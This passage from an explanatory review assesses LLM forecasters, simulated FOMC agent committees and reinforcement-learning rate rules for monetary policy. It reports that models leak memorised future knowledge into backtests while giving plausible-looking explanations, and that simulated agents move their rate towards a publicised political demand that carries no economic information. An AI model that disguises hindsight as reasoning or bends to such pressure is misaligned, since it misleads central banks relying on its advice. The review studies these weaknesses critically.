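In *Fake Date Tests* (2026), Eliseev and Seleznev, two economists at the Bank of Russia, devised a way to check for contamination without waiting for live results. They give an LLM the same economic figures under two different dates, 15 May 2005 and 15 February 2030. In both versions, the lower end of the Fed's rate range is 3%, the economy has grown by 3.6% and inflation is 3.5%. They tell the model to forecast the Fed's rate a year after the stated date, using no knowledge from after May 2002 except the figures supplied. A model that follows the instruction should give much the same forecasts in both cases.

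The test covered Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, using 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025 and 100 forecasts for each version of the prompt. The models forecast the Fed's rate, inflation and GDP growth. All three failed for all three variables, and the gaps between forecasts under the true and false dates were especially large around the financial crisis and the pandemic. The figures for November 2008 showed inflation of 3.7% and growth of 0.8%, and every model gave lower forecasts from them under the true date than under a false date of 2030. Under the true date, the models mostly treated the figures as the start of a recession, while under the 2030 date they gave more weight to the risk of inflation.

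Reading the explanations would not have reliably exposed the problem. DeepSeek-V3.1's explanations for its gloomy 2008 forecasts often mentioned no later event, and they looked sensible until the researchers compared them with the answers for 2030. Other leaks were easy to spot, such as a Qwen3 forecast dated August 2008 that mentioned the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

That example comes from a second version of the test, which lets the model use everything known up to the forecast date. Eliseev and Seleznev added it because a backtest can mislead even when no future information leaks into it. For a date covered by its training text, an LLM can draw on the speeches, policy measures and news of the time as well as the figures in the prompt. It lacks this background when it forecasts for dates after its release. All three models failed the second test too, though either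 missing background or leaked answers could explain a failure on this test.

A model might also fail because it reacts to the dates themselves. Varying the false date up to 2035 revealed some sensitivity, including a seasonal pattern in Qwen3's growth forecasts, but mostly too little to explain the results. Passing wouldn't prove that a model was free of leakage, since the same information could leak into both versions. The tests give good reason to distrust these models' backtests, but they don't show how well the models would forecast live.

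### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to test a model only on dates after its training cutoff. Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) did this at the Bank of England in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, using GPT-3.5, whose training text ended in September 2021, before the surge in UK inflation that peaked in October 2022. They had the model answer the Bank's household survey as imaginary people with the ages, incomes and housing of the real respondents. For the main test, set in February 2023, they gave it recent inflation rates for food, restaurant meals, energy and everything else, but not the overall rate.

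On average, the model put current inflation at 9.4%, compared with 8.6% for the real households and an official figure of 9.2%. Without the price information, its average answer was 2.7%, which shows that it used that information. But the prompt nearly contained the answer, since weighting the four price rises by their shares of household spending gives about 9.9%. The model's answers responded to food and restaurant prices about four times as strongly as their share of spending justified. The researchers had also adjusted the randomness of the model's answers to match the November 2022 survey. At the least random setting, its average answer was 10.8%.

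The model's inflation estimates for later years were too high. Its estimate for a year ahead was 6.1%, compared with 5.1% for households and actual inflation of 3.8%. Its average for five years ahead was 5.4%, compared with 3.9% for households. The model could adjust to a shock larger than any in its data, but it predicted poorly how quickly the shock would fade, which a central bank needs to know. Because the researchers had asked it to imitate households, not professional forecasters, the experiment is only indirect evidence of its forecasting skill.

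A model's stated cutoff may not be its real one. Anesti and colleagues asked a series of OpenAI models about current inflation without giving them any price data. The answers rose by about three points for each year of release date, though some of the models had the same stated cutoff of September 2021. Anesti and colleagues suspect that information about the surge in inflation entered through OpenAI's later fine-tuning on people's ratings of answers. OpenAI has also given two cutoffs for GPT-4 Turbo, April 2023 and December 2023. Eliseev and Seleznev avoid the problem by testing a model only on data from after its release, but these are few at first, and by the time enough have accumulated, the model is out of date. Alam and colleagues published their results 21 months after choosing what was then OpenAI's newest model.

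Researchers can also train a series of models, each only on text written up to a given year. A model trained on nothing written after 2006 can't have memorized the financial crisis. Because training is so expensive, the existing models of this kind are several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading LLMs, as Eliseev and Seleznev point out. Even if a small model's test results are free of hindsight, a central bank can learn little from them about the large model it would want to use.

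A third option is to disguise the data by removing names and dates. Researchers have done this with company accounts and share prices, where thousands of firms look alike. It is harder with a national economy, because a figure such as unemployment of nearly 15% identifies the United States in the spring of 2020 even without a date. Disguise can also remove information that a forecaster would have had at the time. In November 2008 forecasters knew that banks were failing. A model given the same inflation and growth figures without the true date lacks that information, and its forecast may be worse for that reason alone.

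### Newer models with access to the news

The LLMs in these experiments are now outdated. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. (OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since.) All four could search the web, and they produced hourly nowcasts of 16 US indicators, including inflation, employment, GDP and house sales, until each official figure came out. The figures covered November 2025 to March 2026.

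The main comparison was with the median forecast of the professional economists surveyed by Bloomberg. The researchers measured the gap between each model's forecast and that median, and used past data to estimate how far a surprise of that size would move share prices. They then compared this predicted move with the actual move around the release. A model scores zero if it does as well as the professionals, and more if it does better, up to a maximum of 1. The score gives the most weight to the figures that investors care about. But share prices also move for other reasons, so even a perfect forecast would score less than 1. The score also doesn't measure how many percentage points a model's inflation forecast was off by.

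GPT-5 scored +0.004, effectively a tie with the professionals, and the other three models did slightly worse than them. The models did well on production and housing but badly on prices and spending. Consumer prices, retail sales and the PCE price index, which the Fed uses for its inflation target, accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall.

In a second comparison, the researchers simulated betting a dollar each hour, at prediction-market prices, on the range that contained a model's latest forecast. On GDP, three of the four models beat the Atlanta Fed's nowcast, but the New York Fed beat all four. On inflation, the Cleveland Fed and the Bloomberg median beat every LLM. These results are weaker evidence than the number of bets might suggest, because many bets depended on the same outcome. GPT-5's forecasts, for example, led to 1,423 bets on a single GDP figure. The comparison also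 covered only two months of target dates.

GPT-5's forecasts responded to news, unlike GPT-4 Turbo's. Its estimate of March inflation stayed near 2.7% until 8 April 2026, when it jumped to about 3%, close to the figure released two days later. On 8 April, a government report showed a larger fall in petrol stocks than expected, and the Fed published minutes that mentioned the risk of higher inflation. A model with web access could copy other people's forecasts, but Zhao and colleagues ran three checks for copying and found no evidence of it.

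A model's setup also affects its results. In July and August 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was tested alone and as a team in which one copy assigned the work, another did the research and a third checked it independently. It scored −0.080 alone and +0.020 as a team. The single model strayed too far from the professional median and was on the right side of it only 38% of the time. The team stayed much closer and was on the right side 54% of the time. Two months is too short to show that the advantage would last.

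These live results cover figures due within weeks or a few months, but a rate decision depends on inflation a year or two ahead. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so nobody can score a two-year forecast from it until the second half of 2027.

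## Simulated committees and learned rate rules

Anyone can check a predicted rate decision on the day the committee announces the real one, whereas a two-year inflation forecast takes two years to score. Several research groups have used LLM agents to predict the FOMC's decisions. Others have let a program learn its own rule for setting the rate inside a model economy, where it can practise for thousands of simulated years.

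### How the simulated FOMC sets a rate

Kazinnik and Sinclair have run the largest test of a simulated committee, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Before each meeting, their program collects the economic figures available at the time, the FOMC's last statement, members' recent speeches and financial news. It also writes its own version of the Beige Book, the Fed's report on business conditions in its twelve districts. This version can contain errors. For example, the Dallas report it wrote in July 2025 includes a planned steel plant in Ascension Parish, Louisiana, which is in the Atlanta Fed's district.

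Each of the twelve agents receives a profile of a real member, with a career history, known views and recent statements. The April 2026 profile of Kevin Warsh, for example, describes him as a hawk by doctrine (inclined to raise rates to fight inflation) who nevertheless thinks current conditions justify cuts. Each agent then names the rate it favours and states its confidence as a percentage.

The simulated chair opens the meeting by naming the main dilemma without giving a preferred rate. In the first round the agents discuss only the economy, with junior members speaking first so that senior ones don't sway them. In the second round they state their preferred rates. The chair proposes a single rate, the agents signal whether they can accept it, and the chair may revise it before the vote. If a majority votes against the proposal, the committee adopts the median of its members' preferred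 rates.

A formula determines how far an argument moves a listener. The program turns an agent's confidence c into a margin of uncertainty, in basis points:

σ = 25 × (1 − c) / c

An agent with 50% confidence has a margin of 25, and one with 80% confidence a margin of 6.25. Suppose both hear an argument for a rate 20 basis points above their own, and the program gives that argument a margin of 25 (an invented figure). The first agent moves by 10 basis points and the second by about 1. In the runs for April 2026, every agent's average confidence was between 80% and 85%, so none was easy to persuade.

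Kazinnik and Sinclair set the threshold for dissent so that the agents would vote against the chair about as often as real members do. The overall frequency of dissent therefore can't count as evidence that the simulation is realistic.

### The record on 218 past meetings

The backtest covers every FOMC meeting from February 2000 to June 2026, including emergency meetings. The table compares the simulation with three simpler methods. "Direction" means a rise, a cut or a hold, and any change smaller than 12.5 basis points counts as a hold.

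| Method | Mean absolute error, all meetings (basis points) | Right direction, all meetings | Mean absolute error, 74 meetings with a change | Right direction, 74 meetings with a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 8.3 | 90.8% | 12.8 | 91.9% |
| Same opinions, no discussion | 7.5 | 93.1% | 13.6 | 90.5% |
| No change | 12.6 | 66.1% | 37.0 | 0% |
| Taylor rule | 39.6 | 28.4% | 35.0 | 66.2% |

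The simulated committee clearly beats a no-change forecast at meetings where the Fed moved rates. It loses some of that advantage at the other 144 meetings, where the no-change forecast was exactly right and the simulated committee was off by about 6 basis points on average.

The second method starts from the same twelve opinions but replaces the conversation with a fixed voting formula. It did slightly better over the whole sample, so nearly all the accuracy comes from the opinions the agents form before the discussion. In an earlier version, tested on 215 meetings, the error was 29% smaller with discussion than with the formula, according to Fédéric Holm-Hadulla of the ECB, who discussed that version in March 2026 (*Discussion of FOMC in Silico*, 2026). In the July version, Kazinnik and Sinclair no longer find that debate improves the prediction, and they conclude that it mainly produces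 agreement. When they removed the chair's opening or the round on the economy, dissent rose by about 40% and accuracy hardly changed.

The simulation was least accurate when the Fed made its largest rate changes. On 15 March 2020 the Fed cut its rate by a full point, to just above zero, while the simulation cut by about a third of a point. In 2022 the Fed raised its rate by 75 basis points at four meetings in a row. The paper describes the simulation's moves at those meetings as half-point rises, but the rates it lists imply rises of only 36, 38, 23 and 26 basis points. The simulation got the direction right each time, but rises of that size would have left the rate almost two points below the Fed's actual rate after the four meetings.

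The backtest hides that kind of accumulation because it starts every meeting from the Fed's actual rate. If the simulation raises the rate too little in June, it still starts the July meeting from the rate the Fed set. This is a fair way to test a forecast of the next decision, but a machine that replaced the committee would start each meeting from the rate it had set itself. Holm-Hadulla notes that accuracy was much lower in a test without the reset to the Fed's rate. The July paper reports only the test with the reset.

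### Did the model remember the answers?

GPT-4o's training data includes a great deal about past Fed decisions, so the backtest is open to look-ahead contamination. Kazinnik and Sinclair tested how much the model had memorized by asking it for each decision without supplying any economic data. It gave the right rate change for 212 of the 218 meetings (97.2%). Since 196 of the meetings took place before the model's stated training cutoff of October 2023, at least 16 of the correct answers were for later meetings. The Fed left its rate unchanged at 16 of the 22 later meetings, so the model may have recalled every earlier decision and answered "no change" for the rest. Its training data may also include some of the later decisions, if the stated cutoff is wrong.

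The paper gives two reasons for thinking that the simulation doesn't draw on this memory. The first is that its average error was 8.2 basis points before the cutoff and 9.1 after it, a difference that could easily be chance. But the 22 meetings after the cutoff are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the two periods were not equally hard to predict. From November 2023 to June 2026, the Fed lowered its rate by 1.75 points in total and never raised it. Forecasting no change at each of those meetings would have given an average error of 8.0 basis points, lower than the simulation's. Before the cutoff, the same forecast would have had an average error of about 13.1 basis points, much higher than the simulation's.

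The simulation also did little better than a simple forecast of "no change" at predicting direction in the latest period of the paper's breakdown, which covers 23 meetings since September 2023. It was right at 18 of them (78.3%), while "no change" was right at 17.

Memory may not be the cause of this decline. Between December 2015 and mid-2019, when the Fed moved rarely and by a quarter of a point each time, the simulation's average error was 9.9 basis points, against 7.8 for a forecast of no change, even though GPT-4o's training data covered all of those meetings. The simulation seems to add little in such periods, whether or not the outcomes are in the training data. Part of its error comes from unrounded forecasts, such as 3.58%, that no committee would choose.

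Kazinnik and Sinclair also argue that the model wasn't copying answers from memory, because nine of its ten largest errors occurred at meetings whose outcome it could recall. Copying should have made famous meetings like that of March 2020 easy. This is good evidence against plain copying, but it doesn't rule out the subtler contamination seen in the experiments where later knowledge shifted a model's forecasts without fully determining them. In three of its twelve worst errors, the simulation predicted rises in August 2018, November 2018 and January 2022, when the Fed held its rate and then raised it at the next meeting. A model with partial knowledge of later decisions would make errors like these, but so would a good forecaster who had read the Fed's hints, because the Fed usually prepares markets for a rise. Eliseev and Seleznev's false-date test could help to separate the two explanations,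 but Kazinnik and Sinclair don't report one.

### The comparison with market prices

Traders also predict FOMC decisions, and anyone can get their forecasts for free from the prices of interest-rate futures. In the days before a meeting, these prices usually predict the decision correctly. A central bank or an investor would therefore want to know whether a simulated committee is more accurate. The backtest of 218 meetings doesn't include this comparison. Market expectations may even have helped the simulation, since the agents are prompted to consider them and the sample data sheet includes the yield on two-year government bonds, which moves with the expected policy rate.

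Kazinnik and Sinclair have begun to record forecasts in advance. On 10 April 2026 they recorded 3.50% for the April meeting and 3.75% for June, a cut and a rise from the existing midpoint of 3.625%. The Fed held rates both times. Kazinnik and Sinclair then corrected their program, and the new version produced holds at both meetings, but by then the outcomes were known. From July they planned to publish each forecast five to seven days ahead, along with the odds on the betting markets Kalshi and Polymarket. This is the right test, but it produces only four results by the end of 2026.

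The July meeting shows how much the result can depend on the inputs. The paper's forecast for that meeting is 3.58%, which counts as a hold. A separate experiment simulated the same meeting using data from early July, when an oil shock had pushed consumer price inflation to about 4.2%, and the agents' result was 3.81%. The paper doesn't present this as a forecast, but it counts as a rise by the paper's definition. Shortly before the decision, betting markets put the chance of no change at 72–73%, according to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Markets See a Fed Hold*, and the Fed held.

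In *FedSight AI*, Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025) gave their agents the market odds directly. One agent reads the futures prices, a second proposes three possible decisions, and three more, modelled on types of FOMC member, debate and vote. The best version of the system correctly predicted the decisions at 15 of the 16 meetings in 2023 and 2024 (93.75%), and the basic version predicted 14. A forecast of no change at every meeting would have been right nine times. The researchers compared their system with a linear regression (five right) and a random forest (ten), but not with the futures prices they had given it. The agents may have done little more than repeat what traders already expected two days before each meeting.

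FedSight AI also runs on GPT-4o, and six of its 16 meetings took place before that model's cutoff. Hou and colleagues argue that the design of the discussion limits leakage, because the agents work from documents of the time, but they did not test this separately. Leakage is an even greater risk in their comparison with MiniFed, an earlier simulation by Seok and colleagues. MiniFed got six of the eight 2018 meetings right and FedSight AI got all eight, but a model with a cutoff in 2023 could have read about every one of them.

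### Sixty difficult meetings

Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa (2025) ran a harder test in *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs*. They left out every meeting where the Fed made the same decision as at the previous or next meeting, so a forecaster couldn't succeed by extending a trend. From the rest they drew 15 rises, 30 holds and 15 cuts. Seven agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, read the Beige Book and figures for inflation and unemployment from about two weeks before each decision. The researchers told two agents to think as hawks, two as doves and three as neutral members. The agents saw one another's answers and could revise their own for up to ten rounds, and the majority view became the forecast.

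| The Fed's decision | Forecast: rise | Forecast: hold | Forecast: cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise (15) | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Hold (30) | 8 | 20 | 2 |
| Cut (15) | 0 | 11 | 4 |

The paper gives the result as an F1 score of 0.476. F1 combines precision, the share of a forecaster's predicted cuts that really were cuts, with recall, the share of the real cuts that it predicted:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

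For cuts, precision is 4/6 and recall is 4/15, so F1 is 0.38. F1 is 0.47 for rises and 0.58 for holds, and the average of the three is 0.476. A forecaster who always said "hold" would score 0.67 for holds and zero for rises and cuts, an average of 0.22, so the agents did about twice as well by this measure. They got 31 of the 60 meetings right, one more than always saying "hold" would have. They never confused a rise with a cut, but they missed most of the turning points that a central bank's critics or staff would most like to predict.

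These results are some evidence that LLMs don't simply reproduce past decisions from their training data. GPT-4o-mini was probably trained on text about most of these meetings, but it still got nearly half of the decisions wrong.

Debate raised the F1 score from 0.415 to 0.476, a small gain on so few meetings. By Takano and colleagues' own counts, holds rose from 234 of the 420 individual answers before the debate to 296 afterwards, yet they conclude that debate reduced the agents' tendency to predict holds. The agents moved towards the most common answer, much as discussion in the simulated FOMC produced agreement.

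### Pressure from outside and new members

Kazinnik and Sinclair built their committee mainly to run experiments that nobody could run on the real one. In one, the president demanded a rate of 2.625% at the July 2026 meeting, one percentage point below the existing midpoint. When only the chair gave in, the demand had no effect. Between eight and eleven of the other eleven members voted against the chair's proposal, and the committee adopted its median rate instead. When the chair proposed exactly what the president wanted, the result was 3.80%, compared with 3.81% without any pressure.

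A public campaign had more effect. When every agent received a message stating the president's demand, with no economic information, the final rate was 9.7 basis points lower than with private pressure. A public demand for a rise of one percentage point raised the rate by 11.5 basis points. The agents thus moved about a tenth of the way towards what the president asked for. When the chair's proposal was left unchanged, the campaign alone had a smaller effect of 2.6 basis points.

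The paper takes this as a lesson about human committees, and cites President Nixon's pressure on the Fed before the 1972 election as a similar case. It could equally be a fact about LLMs, which often adjust their answers to whatever a prompt emphasises. The experiment included only the agents, so it can't show which explanation is right. The second is more worrying for a central bank that wants a machine's advice, because someone could shift the recommended rate by filling the news with a demand, even one that contained no information about the economy.

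Changing the members had a much larger effect. The researchers invented a period of stagflation, with unemployment rising from 4.3% to 5.4% while inflation stayed above 3%, and ran three different committees through four meetings. The actual committee of mid-2026 ended the year with a rate of 2.96%. Replacing four of its twelve members with well-known former hawks raised the final rate to 4.06%, and replacing four with former doves lowered it to 2.38%. The gap between the hawkish and dovish committees grew gradually to these 168 basis points, as the new hawks and doves were only 37 basis points apart on average at the first meeting.

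Replacing Jerome Powell with Warsh as chair changed the rate by about 2 basis points. Telling the agents to consider only inflation, not employment, raised it by about 6 basis points on average at nine meetings in 2021 and 2022. Kazinnik and Sinclair attribute the small effect of the goal to the Fed's habit of moving gradually. With inflation high and, by 2022, unemployment low, either goal would also have led to much the same policy. But the agents may be imitating the people in their profiles, whatever goal they receive. If so, whoever writes four profiles would have more influence over the rate than whoever writes the mandate.

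Small changes to the program can also change what a profile does. In earlier drafts, the simulated Warsh sided with the doves and asked for a cut. With the July version's fuller profiles, he favours 3.64%, almost exactly the existing rate. According to the paper, the same revision reduced the estimated response to a renewed oil shock by a factor of about ten. Results that change this much between drafts are a poor basis for predicting how a particular chair would behave.

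Holm-Hadulla criticised the design because all the agents read the same material and so differ only in their profiles. Real members may get their information from different sources.

His other criticism is that the formula used for comparison treats the decision as a choice of one number, whereas a real committee also decides what to say about future rates and how many bonds to hold. No alternative can defeat the median member's choice in a majority vote on a single number, but when several issues are decided at once, every option may lose to some other. Suppose three members must choose among (A) a rise with mild language, (B) a hold with a stern warning and (C) a hold with mild language. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The outcome then depends on the order of the votes, and the simulation's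 fallback of adopting the median has no clear meaning.

### Agreeing with the Fed and being right

Every score so far measures agreement with the Fed, so a simulation can lose points for making a better decision. In January 2022, US consumer prices had risen by 7% over the previous year, and the Fed kept its rate close to zero. The simulation would have raised the rate by about 30 basis points, which the backtest counts as one of the simulation's twelve worst errors. The Fed made its first rise seven weeks later, and many economists have since argued that it should have started sooner.

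The scoring also rewards the simulation for repeating the Fed's mistakes. Whenever the Fed waited too long and the simulation did the same, its average error and its score for direction both improved. A simulation with a perfect score on all 218 decisions would have repeated every mistake the Fed made in 26 years, so a high score can't justify giving the machine a vote.

A simulation can also match a committee's rate decision but miss the disagreement behind it. Holm-Hadulla describes a simulation of the Fed's July 2025 meeting in which the agents converged unanimously on 4.42%, in effect a hold. The real committee also held, but two governors voted for a cut.

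To judge the quality of a machine's decisions, researchers would have to estimate what inflation and unemployment would have been if the Fed had followed them. The historical record contains only the results of the rates the Fed chose, so this estimate requires a model of the economy. People who build learned rate rules start with such a model.

### Learning a rule by trial and error

Wang, Feinstein and Chen (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, give a simple example of how a program learns such a rule. They fitted equations to US data from 1955 to 2025 that predict next quarter's inflation, unemployment and output from this quarter's values and the interest rate. Random shocks are added each quarter. In the simplest version the program can raise the rate by half a point, cut it by half a point or leave it alone, and it then suffers a loss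 of

(inflation − 2)² + 0.5 × (unemployment − 4.5)² + 0.1 × (change in the rate)²

The best-performing method, Q-learning, sorts all possible states of the economy into 1,512 boxes. For each box, it stores a table of estimates of the total loss that will follow each of the three moves. The program usually picks the move with the lowest estimate, but one time in ten it picks at random, which lets it find moves whose losses it had overestimated.

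Suppose inflation is 4%, unemployment is 4.5%, and the program raises the rate by half a point. The immediate loss is 4 + 0 + 0.025 = 4.025. The table's old estimate of the total future loss from this move was 100, and the economy now lands in a box where the best move has an estimate of 90. The program discounts future losses by 1% per quarter, so its new estimate is 4.025 + 0.99 × 90, or about 93.1. It moves the old estimate a tenth of the way towards the new one, from 100 to 99.3. After many thousands of such corrections, the program chooses the move with the lowest estimate in each box. None of these steps requires data on what Fed officials did.

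Over simulated periods of up to 20 years, the learned table had an average total loss of 615, compared with 683 for the Taylor rule. Only one of the other five learned methods reported did better than the Taylor rule, and by a tiny margin. The totals varied so much from run to run that even the table's lead may be due to chance.

The researchers also tested never changing the rate, which gave a loss of 715, only 5% worse than the Taylor rule. A real central bank that ignored inflation for 20 years would probably do far worse. The simulation likely understates the harm because its equations were fitted to past data, in which high rates and high inflation occur together. The rate therefore has little effect in the simulated economy, and a program trained there learns that changing the rate hardly matters.

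The best-known study of this kind, Hinterlang and Tänzer's *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning* (2021), a discussion paper of the German central bank, reports a bigger gain. Using US data from mid-1987 to mid-2007, they modelled the economy once with linear equations and once with neural networks, which can represent more complicated relationships. The learning program had to respect the limit on how far interest rates can fall below zero. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), its linear rule cut the central bank's loss by more than 35% compared with common versions of the Taylor rule and with the rates the Fed actually set. Hinterlang and Tänzer report that a more flexible rule cut the loss by over 43% in the neural-network economy.

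Unlike the simulated committees, which copied the Fed, this rule outperformed it. But it did so in a model economy whose equations the researchers had fitted to all twenty years, and they could train the program in it as many times as they wanted. The Fed had to decide in 1990 without knowing how the economy would behave in 2005. The comparison also assumes that the equations would have stayed the same under the new rule, an assumption open to the Lucas critique. The size of the gain depends on the chosen loss function.

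Hinterlang and Tänzer partly answered the first objection by testing their rules in eleven other model economies. According to the *Survey*, inflation and output varied less under their rules than under the Taylor rules. This result is more convincing than the 43%, because the program was not trained in those economies. However, all eleven are similar structural models and may share the same errors. Wang and colleagues ran no comparable check. They warn that training and testing in one fitted economy reveals little about how a rule would perform under structural change or rare events, and they judge the methods not yet ready to guide policy directly.

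Hinterlang and Tänzer's data also end just before the financial crisis. The Fed's rate never fell below 1% in those twenty years, so the program learned about the lower limit only from equations fitted to times when that limit did not bind. Since then the rate has spent about nine years close to zero. Researchers could now score a rule trained on data up to 2007 in model economies fitted by others to later years, which would be a much harder test than either study has reported.

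## What human committees add, and what machine advice does to people

Showing that a machine would set interest rates better than a central bank committee requires some measure of what the committee contributes. It isn't enough for the machine to beat the Taylor rule or predict the Fed's next move. Economists have looked for such a measure in laboratory experiments, where students set the interest rate of a small model economy, and in the Fed's records.

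### Students in charge of the interest rate

Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Fed, believed after serving on the FOMC that committees are slow to act. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, Blinder and Morgan (2000) tested that belief on twenty groups of five students. Most were Princeton undergraduates, and all had taken at least one macroeconomics course.

Each game lasts 20 quarters and starts with unemployment at 5% and inflation at 2%, both on target. At some point in the first ten quarters, a lasting change in demand pushes unemployment up or down by 0.3 percentage points. If the players don't respond with a different interest rate, inflation gradually drifts away from 2%. They see only inflation and unemployment, which also move at random, so they have to work out whether a change is real or just noise. Their score for each quarter is

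100 − 10 × |unemployment − 5| − 10 × |inflation − 2|

and each change in the interest rate costs ten points. The students played ten games alone, ten as a group, ten more alone and ten more as a group.

The groups averaged 88.3 points, compared with 85.3 for the same students playing alone. Leaving aside the penalty for rate changes, the groups' combined misses on inflation and unemployment were about 0.3 points smaller. The groups' first move was in the wrong direction in 9.5% of games, compared with 15.7% for individuals. Groups were no slower. They acted an average of 2.3 quarters after the change in demand, compared with 2.45 for individuals, a difference that could easily be chance. Requiring unanimity instead of a majority made almost no difference to the score. The journal version, Blinder and Morgan (2005), reports the same main findings.

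Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005), in *Committees Versus Individuals*, ran a similar experiment for the Bank of England with 170 students from the London School of Economics in 34 committees of five. The students played four games alone, eight as a committee and four more alone. In the committee games each member voted on a separate computer, and the program set the rate at the median vote. The scoring was harsher, with 40 points off for each percentage point by which output or inflation missed its target. Committees averaged 68 points and individuals 41, so the committees' combined misses were about 0.7 percentage points smaller.

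Some of that gap came from learning, since the individual average includes the first four games, when many students played very badly. Individuals averaged 51 in the last four, still well below the committees' scores.

The committees could talk in half of their games and could see only one another's votes in the other half. They averaged 67 points with discussion and 69 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Simulated committees of LLM agents also gained little or nothing from discussion. But the students all had the same data and simple task, so they had little to tell one another. Lombardelli and colleagues expect discussion to be worth more on a real committee.

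The researchers also ran a formula through the game, and it averaged 85 points, more than the best committee (83) or the best individual (71). The formula came from the model economy's equations and assumed the hidden change in demand was known, while the students had to discover both by playing. A learned rate rule has a similar advantage when tested in the model economy where it was trained.

Both experiments measured only how well people read the economy and respond to it. These are the parts of the job that a machine could most plausibly take over. The experiments did not test how people weigh inflation against jobs, because the scoring formula had already fixed the weights.

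Real committees are often larger than five and have a chair. In *Leadership in Groups* (Blinder and Morgan, 2008), 252 Berkeley students played the Princeton game in groups of four or eight. Half the groups had a leader, the student with the best score when playing alone. The leader announced the group's decisions, broke ties and earned double points. Groups again did better than individuals. Groups of eight hardly did better than groups of four, and those with a leader did no better than those without one.

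### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

One reason why groups do better is that people's mistakes partly cancel out when someone averages their views. How much they cancel depends on how similar the mistakes are. Suppose each of n people makes a forecast whose error has variance s², and the errors of any two people have correlation c. The error of the average forecast then has variance

(n × s² + n(n − 1) × c × s²) / n² = s² × (c + (1 − c)/n)

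The second part, (1 − c)/n, shrinks as the group grows, but c does not. The table shows the group's typical error (the square root of the variance) when one person's typical error is 1.

| Members | c = 0.2 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 12 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| No limit | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

At a correlation of 0.8, twelve members are only slightly better than four, and even a thousand would hardly improve on twelve. The formula may also explain why the Berkeley groups of eight gained so little over groups of four. The formula applies only if the errors average out to zero over time. If all members share a bias, such as always expecting inflation to fall too quickly, averaging will not remove it.

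Averaging may not be the whole explanation. At Princeton, a group's score had almost no relation to the average or median skill of its five members. At the London School of Economics, the committees scored 12.9 points more than their median member did in the last four games alone. Lombardelli and colleagues think that members learned from watching one another's votes. Some of the gain could still come from averaging, because the median of five votes in each period can be better than the votes of a consistently average player.

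The twelve agents in the simulated FOMC share one model and one set of documents, so they probably belong towards the right of the table. Kazinnik and Sinclair don't report the correlation between their agents' errors.

Using models from different companies may help less than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models on multiple-choice tests and similar tasks. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. This suggests that c in the formula is well above zero, although the 60% figure is not c itself and choosing an answer is a different task from forecasting inflation.

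A single machine could still be useful on a human committee if its mistakes were different from the members'. If twelve equally accurate people make errors that have a correlation of 0.2, the typical error of their average forecast is 0.52 times that of one member. Adding an equally accurate machine whose errors are uncorrelated with theirs lowers this to 0.48, while adding a thirteenth such person lowers it only to 0.51.

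### The members against their own staff

Christina and David Romer, economists at Berkeley, asked in 2008 whether FOMC members improve on the staff's forecasts. Members see the staff forecast before they make their own, so they could copy it and change it only where they know better. The Romers looked for the combination of the two forecasts that would have best predicted inflation and unemployment. Suppose the staff forecast inflation of 3% and the members 3.4%. If the members know something useful, the best prediction is above 3%.

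The Romers found that the best combination gave the staff forecast practically all the weight and the members' forecast none. The staff's errors were also smaller on average. They also found evidence that the members' changes had affected interest rates, so the changes weren't harmless. The Romers proposed that the staff present policy options with a forecast for each, and that members choose among them without debating the forecasts. A machine forecaster would fit easily into this arrangement, since the members would only weigh the options.

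Ellison and Sargent (2009), in *A defence of the FOMC*, reply that the Romers misunderstood the purpose of the members' forecasts. In their account, the staff forecast what is most likely to happen, but the members don't fully trust the staff's model and want a policy that works tolerably well even if the model is wrong. To find one, the members imagine an opponent who changes the model, within limits, to do the most damage, and they choose the best response. The forecasts the members publish describe this bad case, so they are less accurate than the staff's, but they still rightly affect the interest rate.

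The members' forecasts were higher than the staff's for inflation but lower for unemployment, which seems to contradict this account because it looks like optimism about jobs. Ellison and Sargent answer that high inflation together with low unemployment is a sign of lasting trouble ahead, and the worst case in their model has this pattern for plausible settings. Their defence shows that sensible policymakers could have produced the Romers' results, but not that the members meant their forecasts as worst cases. Members who were poorer forecasters than the staff could have produced the same results.

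Later studies are more favourable to the members. *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited* (Binder and Wetzel, 2018) finds that policymakers have improved on the staff forecasts in more recent years and add more when the economy is weak or uncertain. *The FOMC versus the Staff* (Filippou, Mitchell and Nguyen, 2023) used language-processing software to turn almost 40 years of meeting transcripts and staff documents into forecasts. What members said about risks added information to the staff's forecasts, mainly about unusually good or bad outcomes for growth and unemployment. For inflation, both what members said and the numbers they gave helped once the researchers drew a wider set of measures from the text.

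In ordinary years, committee members change the staff's forecasts little. From 2007 to 2017, the median FOMC forecast of the next year's PCE inflation differed from the staff's by an average of 0.24 percentage points, and the growth forecast by 0.21, according to Brookings' *The Fed staff forecast vs the median FOMC forecast*. Replacing the members' forecasts with a machine's would therefore lose little most of the time. If Binder and Wetzel are right, it would lose the most in bad or uncertain times, when Danielsson also expects machines to be weakest.

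### What members disagree about

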